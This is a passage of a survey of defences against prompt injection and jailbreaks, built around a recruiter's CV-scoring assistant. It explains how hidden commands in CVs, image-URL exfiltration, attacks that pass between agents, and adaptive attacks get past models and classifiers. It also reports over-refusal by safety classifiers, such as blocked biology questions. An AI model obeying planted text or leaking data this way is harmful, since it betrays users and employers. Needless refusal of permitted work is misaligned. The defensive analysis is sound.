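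SecAlign always planted the extra instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In an agent, that is often the user's request. A model trained this way returned an empty answer when asked to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment. The recruiter's assistant might also return nothing when asked to score a CV. It would still get a perfect result on a test that counted only successful attacks, because it wouldn't obey any hidden commands either.

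Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the planted instructions at the beginning of the data, so the model can rely less on position to spot them. It also trains the model on its own answers. SecAlign had used answers from an older model, and training on those also pulls a model towards the older one's style.

| Llama-3.3-70B | Undefended | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tasks completed | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
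| AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Web tasks completed | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
| Planted questions answered | 99.7% | 12.4% | 4.0% |

The rise from 59.8% to 84.5% is specific to this model. The undefended version often failed to make tool calls or repeated the same ones, and the researchers don't know why the training fixed this. The usual trade-off is clearer in the newer Qwen3.6-27B, whose AgentDojo score fell from 89.7% to 87.6% while the attack success rate fell from 26.7% to 2.2%.

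An employer can download a model trained this way and run it without extra computation per request. The defence still fails against a determined attacker, and an automated search with full access to the 70B model succeeded 47% of the time.

### Building the source into the model's input

With all these defences, a word in the CV and the same word in the recruiter's request normally start out as the same vector inside the model. The model has to work out the difference from tags and surrounding text. *ASIDE* changes the vectors themselves. *ASIDE* leaves the vector *e* of an instruction token unchanged and rotates the vector of a data token by 90 degrees:

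$$e_{\text{data}} = R\,e$$

*R* is a fixed rotation, so it adds nothing for the model to learn. It also preserves the lengths of the vectors and the angles between them, so "accountant" and "bookkeeper" remain as similar to each other within the CV as before. Like datamarking, the rotation marks every token with its source, but a candidate can't add or remove this mark by typing.

Ordinary instruction training teaches the model what the rotation means. *ASIDE* reports better separation of instructions and data, with no loss in general performance and no training on attacks.

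This method can still fail because software has to decide which tokens to rotate. If the recruiter pastes the CV into the request and the application treats all of it as instructions, the hidden command gets the vectors meant for instructions. The model may also identify the source correctly and still follow the command. Using the method requires retraining the model, which a developer who rents one from a provider can't do.

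### Training against an automated attacker

The training sets described so far are fixed, and a model can learn their particular attacks without becoming much safer against others. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's attempt to solve this with an attacker model that keeps learning. OpenAI trained the model, also called GPT-Red, to find prompt injections and, to a lesser extent, jailbreaks, and uses it only internally.

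Each round of training starts with an ordinary task and a place where an outsider could plant text, such as the CV in a CV-scoring task. GPT-Red receives a goal, such as getting the defending model to send out private data, and can try several versions of an attack on that model before submitting one. Automatic checks reject attacks that change anything an outsider couldn't control.

The defender then does the task with the attack in place. GPT-Red gets a reward if the attack succeeds. The defender gets one for resisting the attack and completing the task, so it gains little from learning to return empty answers. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

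OpenAI trained its attacker model, GPT-Red, against many defenders at once because, in early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of attacks. The training used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. OpenAI then added GPT-Red's attacks to the training of GPT-5.6.

In a copy of a public competition, GPT-Red successfully attacked the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human attackers succeeded in 13%, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026). GPT-5.6 was much harder to attack, but how much harder depends on the test.

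| Test of GPT-5.6 | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Direct injections by GPT-Red | 0.05% |
| Indirect injections by GPT-Red in the competition's scenarios | Under 4% |
| Attacks recorded from human competitors | None, after correcting one grading error |
| Strong attacks, tasks and domains held back from training | From 11% to just under 50% |

The last row best shows how GPT-5.6 handles unfamiliar attacks. OpenAI trained the model on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also excluded from training one dataset from each domain and all tasks in which an agent writes code. Some of the failures are grading errors, and these attacks were hard by design. The 0.05% figure comes from attacks by the same model that supplied GPT-5.6's training examples.

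None of these figures predicts the failure rate of a real application. The competition test, for example, left out the safeguards that surround the model in OpenAI's products.

GPT-5.6 also differs from earlier models in many other ways, so GPT-Red may not account for all of the improvement. Wallace and colleagues provide clearer evidence from a smaller controlled experiment, in which they trained defenders against different kinds of attacker. Defenders trained against a learning attacker became more robust on held-out tests than those trained against a fixed one.

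OpenAI says that GPT-5.6's normal capabilities were unaffected and that the model didn't gain its robustness by refusing legitimate requests, but the announcement gives no figures for this. GPT-Red has had less training on images, attacks that span several messages, and jailbreaks. According to the paper, robustness "remains far from solved".

### Source or familiar attacks?

A harmless request planted in untrusted text can help show whether a model has learned to recognise the role of each piece of text or has memorised attacks, because the request doesn't resemble a familiar attack.

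*Meta-SecAlign* includes such a test, based on Zverev and colleagues' dataset of harmless questions planted in data. Chen and colleagues strengthened the questions with known attack techniques and, for commercial models, returned the data through a tool. GPT-5 answered 52.6% of the questions, although only 0.2% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded against it. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro were 74.6% and 2.3%. Llama-3.3-70B with Meta-SecAlign had low rates on both tests, 4.0% and 1.9%.

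This suggests that the commercial models' responses depended more on the content of a request than on its source. The models may have identified the source and answered anyway, since an extra answer does no harm. But the candidate's hidden command is also unremarkable, because sending invitations is part of the assistant's job. The planted questions may therefore be the more relevant test for the recruiter's employer.

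Meta-SecAlign seems to have taught the model something about where text comes from, since the protection carried over to agents even though the training used only generic tasks. The trained model was also better at treating commands as text to work on. When asked to rephrase commands without carrying them out, it did so correctly 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the undefended model. Even so, the automated search had a 47% success rate, so an attacker can still overcome the training.

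In *Know Thy Enemy*, Chang, Li and colleagues (2026) train a model to list every instruction in its context, check each one against the system prompt, and then decide which to follow. Across four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the method resisted 91% to 98% of attacks on average, depending on the type of harm.

That method could work poorly on the recruiter's CV. The system prompt allows the assistant to send invitations, so a command in the CV to send one doesn't obviously conflict with it. The developer could add a rule that CVs never contain valid instructions, but the model can only apply that rule if it can identify which text is the CV.

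GPT-5.6's resistance to one class of attack that exploits role confusion was 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. Its results on unfamiliar domains suggest that it learned more than a list of phrases, but the evidence doesn't settle whether it now tracks roles better or has learned to spot that class of attack. Probes like those of Ye and colleagues could help distinguish these explanations, but they require access to the model's internal states.

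A developer can still run a simple version of the test on any model by adding a harmless, unrelated question to some ordinary CVs and counting how often the assistant answers it. The recruiter then asks the same question directly, to check that the assistant still answers its user.

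## Screening inputs, internal states and outputs

Role tags and training only lower the chance that the recruiter's assistant follows a hidden command. A screening check is separate code or a separate model that can stop a request even after an attacker has misled the assistant's model. A developer or provider can run the check before the model starts writing, while it writes, or after it finishes.

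| Place | What the check can inspect | What it misses | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before generation | The request, the CV and any other input | How the model will respond | The model may have to wait for the verdict |
| During generation | The input, the model's internal states and the output so far | Harm that only becomes clear later in the output | Little, if the check keeps pace with the model |
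| After generation | The complete output, including any tool call | Harm that depends on facts outside the text | The user waits for the whole answer |

A check in any of these places can also block harmless requests, and it is easy to underestimate how many.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose an application reads a million documents, of which 100 are hostile, and its detector flags 99% of the hostile documents and 1% of the harmless ones. The detector flags 99 hostile documents and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than one in 100 flagged documents is hostile.

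If π is the share of documents that are hostile, *t* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of harmless documents that it flags, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

When attacks are rare, *f* matters far more than *t*. In this example, catching every attack would add one true alarm. Reducing *f* to 0.01% would leave about 100 false alarms, so about half of all alarms would be real.

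Attacks may be even rarer than this on the open web. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found just over 12,000 injections, or about 10 per million. At that rate, the same detector would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every real one. Hidden commands are more common in CVs, appearing in up to about one in 1,000. At that upper rate, roughly one alarm in 11 would be real.

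Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. Automatically rejecting every flagged CV would be unfair to many honest candidates, while asking the recruiter to read them would only take time. The application could also pass flagged CVs to a second detector. In the original example, 98 hostile and 100 harmless documents would remain flagged if the second detector had the same error rates as the first and their mistakes were unrelated. If both detectors made the same mistakes, the second would remove no false alarms.

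### Checking the input

The simplest input check searches for phrases from earlier attacks. David C warns against relying on this, because an attacker can reword a command in endless ways. The check can also block harmless text, such as the CV of a security specialist who quotes one of the phrases when describing past work.

A learned text classifier can recognise wording that isn't on any list. Damianakis and Psounis name PromptShield and DataSentinel as examples. These detectors don't need access to the internals of the model they protect, so a developer can use them with a model rented from a provider.

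Adding a classifier to a list of phrases doesn't necessarily stop a persistent attacker. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), from the testing company Swept AI and the University of Michigan, tested fixed patterns together with a classifier built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their automated attacker tried to extract secrets from an assistant's system prompt, making ten attempts per round and learning from the responses. It got past this combination in round 39, sooner than it got past any other defence tested on its own. These were direct attacks on secrets, so the result is weaker evidence about commands hidden in CVs, where a classifier also can't always tell whether a sentence is meant for the recruiter or the assistant.

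### Reading the model's internal states

A detector can look for attacks in the internal states that a model computes as it reads and writes. TaskTracker checks these states for signs that the model has drifted from its task, while Attention Tracker checks the model's attention weights. Both need access to the model's internals, so a developer who can only use the model through an API can't add them.

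Anthropic argues that internal states are much harder for attackers to manipulate than the final output. But a detector that uses internal states may still miss successful attacks. In Gupta and Tembey's tests on Qwen, PIShield detected failed injections better than successful ones.

Providers have published much more about checks for jailbreaks, and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented case.

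### How Anthropic trained its classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes two classifiers that guard a model against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One screens the prompt before generation, and the other screens the output as the model generates it.

The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language about what the model may and may not discuss. For example, the model may explain the properties of household chemicals but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training writes many examples of allowed and forbidden requests and answers. The researchers then translate and rephrase these examples, rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks, and use a model to generate new attacks. They add harmless text from contractors and fine-tune language models on all of this data. To cover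 a new danger, they can change the rules and generate new examples.

The output classifier has to judge an answer before it is complete. After each token *n*, it gives a probability *p<sub>n</sub>* that the full text will be harmful. The label *y* is 1 if the full text is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{next}} + \sum_{n=1}^{T} -\big[\,y \ln p_n + (1-y)\ln(1-p_n)\big]$$

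*T* is the number of tokens. The first term is the usual next-token prediction loss, weighted by λ, and helps to stabilise training. The second penalises wrong judgements at every position. If the text is harmful, a predicted probability of harm of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, while 0.1 adds 2.30.

When the probability passes a threshold, software stops the output. The user may already have read the earlier tokens, but never receives the rest.

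### Testing the first version

Sharma and colleagues first tested a strict prototype. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for prizes of up to $15,000. Nobody found a single jailbreak that drew answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One report appeared to show such a jailbreak, but only because a software error had let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged the output.

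Willison was disappointed that the goal was a single universal jailbreak, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also expose a worrying gap. Nine reports got answers to more than six questions at the half-detail standard. The researchers think many of these answers scored well because they were long, and were less useful than their scores suggest.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product. In a sample of the participants' attempts, 14% succeeded with only the model's safety training in place. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and using both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%.

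A revised version was much more practical. It cut the success rate of automated jailbreak attacks from 86% to 4.4% and required 23.7% more computation. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, it raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to make a model guarded by classifiers answer eight forbidden questions. Anthropic's web post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. An automatic grader told participants whether the answers were detailed enough, which is feedback real attackers wouldn't have. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged during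 the test, whereas in normal use it could have responded to the attacks.

### The 2026 successor

The original classifiers checked the request and the answer separately. Some attacks succeeded because neither looked harmful alone, or because the answer made sense only alongside the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced them with an exchange classifier, which reads the request together with the answer as the model writes it.

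That took 50% more computation than the old pair of classifiers. The researchers then reduced the computation by adding a small classifier that screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. In the final version, a linear probe does the first screening. The table compares the four systems. A jailbreak counts as serious if it answered more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

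| System | Computing cost relative to the old pair | Serious jailbreaks found | Attack queries | Share of ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

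The probe adds little computation because it reuses numbers that the guarded model computes anyway. In the researchers' example, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate model needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Training the probe raises a problem that also affects the older output classifier. A harmful answer may open with the same words as a harmless one. If training labels every token by the outcome of the whole exchange, the probe learns to give that shared opening a 50% chance of being harmful. The researchers therefore average the probe's score over 16 tokens and weight each position *t* by

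$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s} e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

Here *z̄<sub>t</sub>* is the averaged score and τ, set to 1, controls how unequal the weights are. Positions that look harmless get little weight, so the probe can score a harmless opening as harmless. A high score in a harmless exchange gets a large weight and so a large penalty. The averaging also stops a single odd token from triggering an alarm.

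When the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

In tests on past attacks, the probe's scores matched a separate classifier's less closely than two separate classifiers' scores matched each other. A second check is most useful when it doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes, as in the example with a million documents.

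Anthropic ran the final system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, but the system as a whole flagged only 0.05%. If the probe had refused requests by itself at the same threshold, it would have blocked all of that 5.5%.

### How much better is the successor?

There is a strong case that the final system costs less. Anthropic estimates that it adds about 1% to the cost of running a model. The improvement in refusals is smaller than Anthropic's headline figure of an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues measured the older design's refusal rate at 0.073% on production traffic, which makes the drop about a third. Both intermediate systems refused less often than the final one.

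The evidence for greater robustness is also weaker than it looks, because the counts are so small. Testers found one serious jailbreak in 198,000 queries. At the rate found for the version with two classifiers in sequence, they would have expected 1.7, so the result barely distinguishes the two systems. At the old pair's rate they would have expected 3.7, but if the queries were independent, they would still have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The systems also guarded different models in the tests, and the researchers changed the questions and prizes partway through the series.

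In about 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system. But experts outside the prize programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers in sequence, using automated tools and considerable effort. In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced what it believes is the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. AISI identifies the system it attacked by citing results from the 2025 public test, so the attack may not work on the successor.

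### When a check blocks a whole subject

People who work on a sensitive subject can face a much higher refusal rate than an average of 0.05% suggests. Claude Fable 5 is an extreme example, because Anthropic launched it with almost all biology questions blocked. When a classifier flags a request, the system passes it to a less capable Claude model, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early data, in which more than 95% of sessions had no fallback.

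Scientists would see that figure very differently. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, published by DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5's accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56% in independent testing affected by its safeguards. How much less useful this made the model depends on how the testers counted blocked questions.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a partial fix, in which the company rewrote the biology rules with advice from experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests, which mostly benefited everyday health questions and education. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback.

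Telling users about a block also has a drawback, because attackers can probe a safeguard they can see. In a statement that Willison quotes, Anthropic gave this as the reason it had at first hidden one set of Fable 5's safeguards. It said a visible safeguard has to be robust to probing, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and produce few false alarms. Anthropic later called this the wrong trade-off and made the fallbacks visible.

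Suppose the recruiter's employer starts hiring toxicologists and the assistant runs on a model like this. Some CVs might trigger a fallback, so two applicants for the same job could get their scores from different models. The developer should record which model produced each score and test the assistant on CVs from the fields it will handle.

### Checking the finished output

After generation, ordinary code can check the complete output against fixed rules. These rules are an enforced boundary and take very little computation. However, the application has to hold back text until the code has checked it, so users may not be able to read an answer as it appears.

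Deep and colleagues make the strongest case for an output filter that blocks any response containing text from the system prompt. They put three secrets, including an access token, in the system prompt of an assistant running on Gemini 2.5 Pro with the provider's safety filters off. They compared nine configurations, including one with no defence, using more than 20,000 attacks.

| Defence | Result against the automated attacker |
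|---|---|
| Input patterns and classifier | Severe leak in round 39 |
| Security rules in the prompt | Severe leak in round 49 |
| Delimiters around user input | Severe leak in round 84 |
| Priorities stated in the prompt | Severe leak in round 247 |
| Security rules at the start and end of the prompt | Severe leak in round 277 |
| Output filter | No leak in 500 rounds |
| All of these together | No leak in 500 rounds |

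Most of these defences had looked much better after 25 rounds. The researchers then ran both configurations with the output filter three times each, at 5,000 attacks per run. They report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, although six runs of 5,000 attacks would total 30,000.

The zero may be too low, because the program that scored the attacks looked for the same kind of exact match as the filter. The researchers acknowledge that both could have missed a secret that the model reworded or encoded. A known secret is also unusually easy to match, since the developer can give the filter the exact string. The researchers report no rate of wrongly blocked answers, and a filter that blocks text from the system prompt might stop a harmless answer that quotes the job description.

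The remaining configuration, which had every defence except the output filter, leaked in 23 of 5,000 attacks. The worst leak scored 0.10 and a single secret would have scored 0.30, so by the study's own measure, the other defences together also kept all three secrets safe in that run, though some fragments of the system prompt leaked.

Swept AI sells tests of AI systems, and the paper recommends that organisations restrict sensitive applications to trusted staff until "tools like Swept AI" have verified their defences. That commercial interest is a reason to want independent replication. It doesn't affect the paper's more basic advice to keep secrets out of prompts, since a model can't reveal a password it never receives.

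For the recruiter's assistant, a fixed rule could stop a letter that contains another candidate's phone number. It would be much worse at catching Thursday's abusive letter, because a letter can be cruel without using any word on a list. A learned classifier could catch more abusive letters, but it would also stop some blunt but acceptable rejections. The delay would matter little because nobody needs to read the letter while the assistant is still writing it.

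Logs can help defenders detect and investigate attacks that get past screening. David C recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output. An attacker will probably need several attempts, so failed tool calls may give an early warning. But logging also means keeping personal data for longer. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and says this does real harm to its relations with customers.

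Monday's invitation would be the hardest output to catch. It might be polite, correctly formatted and addressed to a real candidate, and the hidden command might also have made the assistant record a score above 7. Checking the wording can't reveal that the candidate is unqualified, so the developer also has to restrict when the assistant can send invitations.

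## Limiting what a misled model can do

A command hidden in a job applicant's CV may get past the role tags, the training and the detectors, and the model may then follow it. A developer can still limit the damage by identifying each way untrusted text could lead to harm and blocking it with ordinary code.

### Three properties that let data escape

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving an agent three things at once: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information outside. If an agent has all three, an attacker can plant a command in the untrusted content that makes the agent fetch private data and send it out. The recruiter's assistant reads CVs from strangers and sends email, so it has all three if it can also open other candidates' files.

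A misled model can leak data without an email tool. It can put the data in the address of a web request, an image that loads from another site, or a link that the user clicks.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot made public in June 2025, allowed an outsider's email to get Copilot to leak private data that the recipient had access to. Willison mentions it alongside more than a dozen similar exploits in other products. Vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave, which leaves the model as easy to mislead as before.

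Salesforce repaired a flaw in its Agentforce product this way. According to Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, the untrusted text arrived through a public form for sales enquiries. When an employee asked the agent about the enquiry, the agent put customers' email addresses into an image's URL, and loading the image sent them out. Salesforce already blocked images from unapproved sites, but one domain on its approved list had expired, and researchers registered it. Salesforce corrected the list and stopped the agent from producing links to untrusted domains.

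A list of approved addresses protects data only if no attacker can receive anything at those addresses. The list in Anthropic's Claude Cowork included Anthropic's own developer service, where an attacker could collect stolen files in their own account. In July 2026, Ayush Paul showed that Claude's tool for opening web pages could leak a user's name and employer, because it could follow links on pages it had already opened. Anthropic stopped the tool from following them, but its October rule for hosted agents still allows such links.

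OpenAI offers a stricter option called Lockdown Mode, which limits the network requests ChatGPT can make. OpenAI says planted text can still make an answer wrong in this mode. Willison likes the design because the limits don't depend on a model's judgement. But he points out that the mode's existence implies that ordinary ChatGPT lacks robust protection against determined data thieves.

### The Rule of Two

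Monday's false invitation didn't leak any data, so a developer who looked only for the trifecta could miss it. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more kinds of harm. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse injections, it says, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
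- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs to read untrusted content, access sensitive data or systems, and communicate externally should act only under supervision, such as a person's approval. In Meta's example of an assistant that manages someone's email, the developer could let it read only messages from trusted senders, deny it access to real data and systems, or restrict whom it can write to. These abilities can also change during a session. For example, an agent might browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

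In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison objects that Meta's diagram wrongly marked agents as safe if they can read untrusted text and change things but can't see private data. Such agents may still do harm. He adds that an exception for this combination would spoil the rule's simplicity.

Meta answers this by defining the second property to cover sensitive systems as well as private data. An agent without that property might work in a test environment, where its actions affect nothing important. On this reading, the recruiter's assistant has access to a sensitive system because it can send real interview invitations, so the rule would require supervision. But the rule then protects developers only if they recognise every sensitive system. Meta describes the rule as a supplement to older principles, such as giving software no more access than it needs.

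### Why the limits belong in software

A developer could try to impose these limits by writing them into the system prompt. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) tested this with a concert ticket assistant that could fetch web addresses. The system prompt listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse all others. These instructions stopped every direct attack on seven models.

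The researchers then planted an instruction in a concert review, which the assistant read when an innocent user asked about the event. Six models resisted all ten attempts, but Llama 3.3 70B fetched and disclosed private records all ten times. It had done so only six times when its system prompt contained no restrictions. The researchers had also adapted the planted text to the restrictions, so the increase doesn't show that the restrictions made the model less safe. The ten attempts also took place in a single conversation, so an early success may have made later ones more likely.

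The tests date from April 2026, and newer models might all resist this attack. But the same prompt worked on six models and failed completely on another, so a developer who changes models can't assume that a written restriction will still hold. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend letting the model name an event while the application builds the address. A misled model could then ask about the wrong concert but couldn't reach the private records.

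The recruiter's assistant can work similarly. The model names a candidate, and the application looks up the email address in the employer's records. Having a login for the email system isn't enough to justify sending a message. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions someone has authorised.

### Six patterns for safer agents

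Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) base *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard with current models, so their six design patterns limit what an agent can do.

| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
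|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Nothing, if it arrives in the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes a list of tool calls before it reads any data | Change the content of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, which another step combines with the rest | Change the answer about its own document |
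| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads the data and has no tools | Falsify what the second model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and models without tools | Falsify the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The application removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the step that comes before the removal |

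The last pattern is mainly for direct injections. If a customer tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount, the model can turn the request into a database query, then write the offer from the query's results without seeing the request again.

One of the paper's case studies is an assistant that screens CVs. A separate model reads each CV and returns a score, or fixed fields such as years of experience, and software then ranks the candidates. A command hidden in a CV to reject everyone from a particular company fails because the model that reads it is given no other CVs. The candidate can still raise their own score, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept because an especially attractive CV would do the same.

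The comparison is less convincing for Monday's incident, because the recruiter can see an exaggerated claim on the page and ask about it, while a hidden command may produce a high score for no visible reason. If a score of 7 triggers an invitation, the candidate also gets the interview without influencing the email tool.

### CaMeL on the recruiter's assistant

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, follows the code-then-execute pattern and also attaches permissions to each piece of data. For the recruiter's request, it could work like this:

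1. A planning model receives the request and a description of the tools, but not the CV. It writes a short program that opens the CV, obtains a score, looks up the candidate's address, and sends a standard invitation if the score is 7 or higher.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When it opens the CV, it records where the text came from and who may read it.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the CV and returns a score. The interpreter records that the score came from the CV.
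4. The program compares the score with 7. The planning model sees neither the CV nor the score.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the records against a policy. The policy might require that the address come from the employer's files and that the recipient be allowed to read everything in the message.

If the hidden command is to send another candidate's file to a stranger, nothing happens, because the quarantined model can't send anything and the program has no step that would send the file. If the command is to give a score of 9, however, the program may send the invitation as planned.

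The developer could add a policy that blocks any invitation based on a value from a CV. But legitimate scores also come from CVs, so the recruiter would have to approve every invitation. Software can record that a CV influenced a score, but it can't determine whether the influence came from the candidate's experience or from a command written in the CV.

CaMeL's protection can also fail when several agents work together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes how a command planted in a database passes through two agents, which both treat it as untrusted data. A third agent, which sends email, then receives the command as part of its instructions, so its planning model reads the command directly and can leak private information. To prevent this, agents have to pass along a record of where each text came from with the text itself.

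### Labels and permissions in FIDES

FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, also tracks where data comes from. Information-flow control is an older security method that attaches labels to data and uses them to decide where the data may go. If a program derives a value *z* from *x* and *y*, it combines their labels:

$$\ell_z = \ell_x \sqcup \ell_y$$

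The symbol ⊔ means combining two labels so that the restrictions of both apply. One kind of label marks whether data is trusted, and a result is trusted only if everything that went into it is. A second kind lists who may read the data. If the recruiter and the hiring manager may read a CV, and the recruiter and the payroll office may read a salary note, only the recruiter may read a text based on both.

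The labels feed into two main policies. Software allows a consequential action only if trusted data alone led to it. It allows a message only if

$$R \subseteq S$$

where *R* is the set of recipients and *S* the set of people who may read the content. The second policy doesn't stop an injection from influencing the agent, but it limits what the injection can leak.

A model's output gets the combined label of everything in its context, because software can't tell exactly which parts influenced it. If the recruiter's assistant read a CV directly, all its later output would count as untrusted and it could no longer send an invitation. FIDES therefore stores untrusted data in variables and shows the planning model only their names. The planning model can pass a variable to a tool or have an isolated model answer a question about its contents.

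In FIDES, the model can also open the variable and read its contents, but the software then blocks later actions that require trusted data. This makes FIDES more flexible than CaMeL, whose plan can't change in response to what a tool returns.

Sometimes the planning model needs a little information about the data. For example, it may need to create a calendar event only if an email contains a meeting request. The isolated model can answer yes or no, so at most one bit of information from the email reaches the planning model. FIDES can include this limit in the label, and a policy may then allow an action that depends on the answer.

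A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and a score from 1 to 10 carries at most log<sub>2</sub> 10, or about 3.3, bits. Both are too small to carry a new command to the assistant, such as an instruction to forward a file, but either can still be wrong. A wrong score can get an interview for a job applicant who would otherwise have been rejected.

### Security and usefulness on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and compared it with a basic agent that reads everything directly. The task figures below are averages across AgentDojo's four environments, measured without attacks.

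| Agent | Successful injections | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policies | 152 | 84% |
| Basic, with policies | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES, no policies | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES, with policies | 0 | 50% |

The policies prevented every attack that counted, but the protected agents completed far fewer tasks. FIDES completed more tasks than the basic agent under the same policies, by about 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with the stronger o1 model. Some remaining failures occurred because the model misused variables. Others were unavoidable under the policies, such as banking tasks in which the agent had to follow instructions in a file.

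The zero results depend partly on how the researchers set up the test. They labelled a type of data as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so an attack could never arrive in a field marked as trusted. A developer labelling a real application wouldn't know in advance where attacks would appear. The researchers also excluded cases they judged harmless or outside the policies, including attacks that changed the text of an answer without changing the agent's actions.

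CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. It allowed no successful injections under its own assumptions about the attacker. These figures come from *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026). CaMeL's test used a different model from the FIDES tests in the table, so the results don't show which design is better.

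Narisetty and colleagues compared seven such systems and criticised the tests used to validate them, which mostly relied on attacks older than the defences. Similar tests had made many earlier defences look stronger than they were. Narisetty's team, who work for a company building its own agent security tools, then tried an adaptive attack on Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of rules.

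Progent reduced the average success rate of standard attacks on a small Qwen2.5-7B agent from 25.8% to 4.2%. The adaptive attack targeted Progent's rule writer, the only part that uses a language model, and succeeded 2.6% of the time. That is encouraging, although the researchers suspect that disguising the command also made the agent less likely to follow it. Progent lowered task completion from 45% to 27% and required about 15 times as many model calls.

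These designs may also work less well with very general tools. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent and the main principle of CaMeL to agents that run commands on a computer, and found no clear reduction in successful attacks from either. The test didn't use the full CaMeL system, so it is only weak evidence about CaMeL itself. But a permission to run commands covers far more than a permission to send a standard invitation, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that an attacker can combine apparently harmless commands to do damage.

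### Asking a person to approve

Software can request a person's approval before it carries out an action that the rules would otherwise block. On Monday, the recruiter could have stopped the invitation by comparing it with the CV. But the recruiter might not have checked, especially after approving 50 legitimate invitations that morning.

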